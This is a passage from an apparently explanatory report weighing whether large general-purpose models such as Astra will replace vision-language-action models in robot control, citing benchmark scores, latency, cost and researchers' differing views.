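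The notes fit the corrections, but they don't prove that writing a correction down caused it, because a model that kept trying different positions would also succeed sometimes. The test that exposed the weak link in DeepThinkVLA would help here, for example by changing "right arm" to "left arm" in a note and seeing which arm moves next. The result would apply only to the notes, since most of the reasoning in OpenAI's models is hidden.

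### Whether such models will replace VLAs

Roboticists interviewed for *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) disagree about how much of robot control large models will take over. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks it entirely possible that one large model will both reason well and control a robot well. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doesn't expect Astra to "just take over everything". Shen points out that it is slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on the robot, which would need a small model of its own in case the internet connection failed.

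Two facts favour the first view. One is that the models have improved quickly. According to Zhang and colleagues, models that Anthropic tested in July 2026 completed at most 5.5% of a set of LIBERO tasks. On RoboDojo, GPT-5.5 scored 0.9% and Astra 22.5% with the same harness. The other is that a VLA needs demonstrations of a new task or a similar one, while a general-purpose model can attempt the task from a description. Cai and colleagues ran the same general-purpose model on all eight of the real robots they tried.

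The strongest argument against having these models command robots directly is delay. On RoboDojo at the standard limit, Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing for at most 76 seconds of motion. The humanoid in the tests by Cai and colleagues spent about 90% of each run waiting for the model, and one attempt at moving an object took over an hour. The Galbot Team also had Astra steer a simulated robot's walking through an obstacle course. Thirty seconds of movement took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours, and none of its five attempts reached the goal. Even a model several times faster could still be too slow for tasks that need quick reactions, such as steadying a falling cup.

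Cost matters less but is not small. Cai and colleagues estimate about $1 per million tokens, because the model has already processed roughly 98% of the text it reads. At that rate, a RoboDojo run costs around $12 with the standard limit and $39 with the extended one. Moving a can of soup and then some cream cheese, which Astra did without failing, cost a little over $1 and took 58 minutes. Prices will fall, and a household might pay that much for some chores, but probably not for putting away groceries.

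The results so far suggest that the two kinds of model will work together for a while, in roles that depend on the task. Astra already does better without a VLA when moving rigid objects in unfamiliar scenes. For tasks with a lot of contact and plenty of recorded demonstrations, the VLA supplies most of the movement and the larger model catches its mistakes. It is unclear how often the larger model needs to check the VLA's actions. Reviewing four at a time was enough on RoboDojo, but a real kitchen may need more frequent checks.

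General-purpose models may also change robotics without controlling robots directly. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to make simulated environments and training data, which would help smaller, faster models learn. ECoT had already taken this approach in 2024, training a robot model to produce reasoning from examples written by Gemini.
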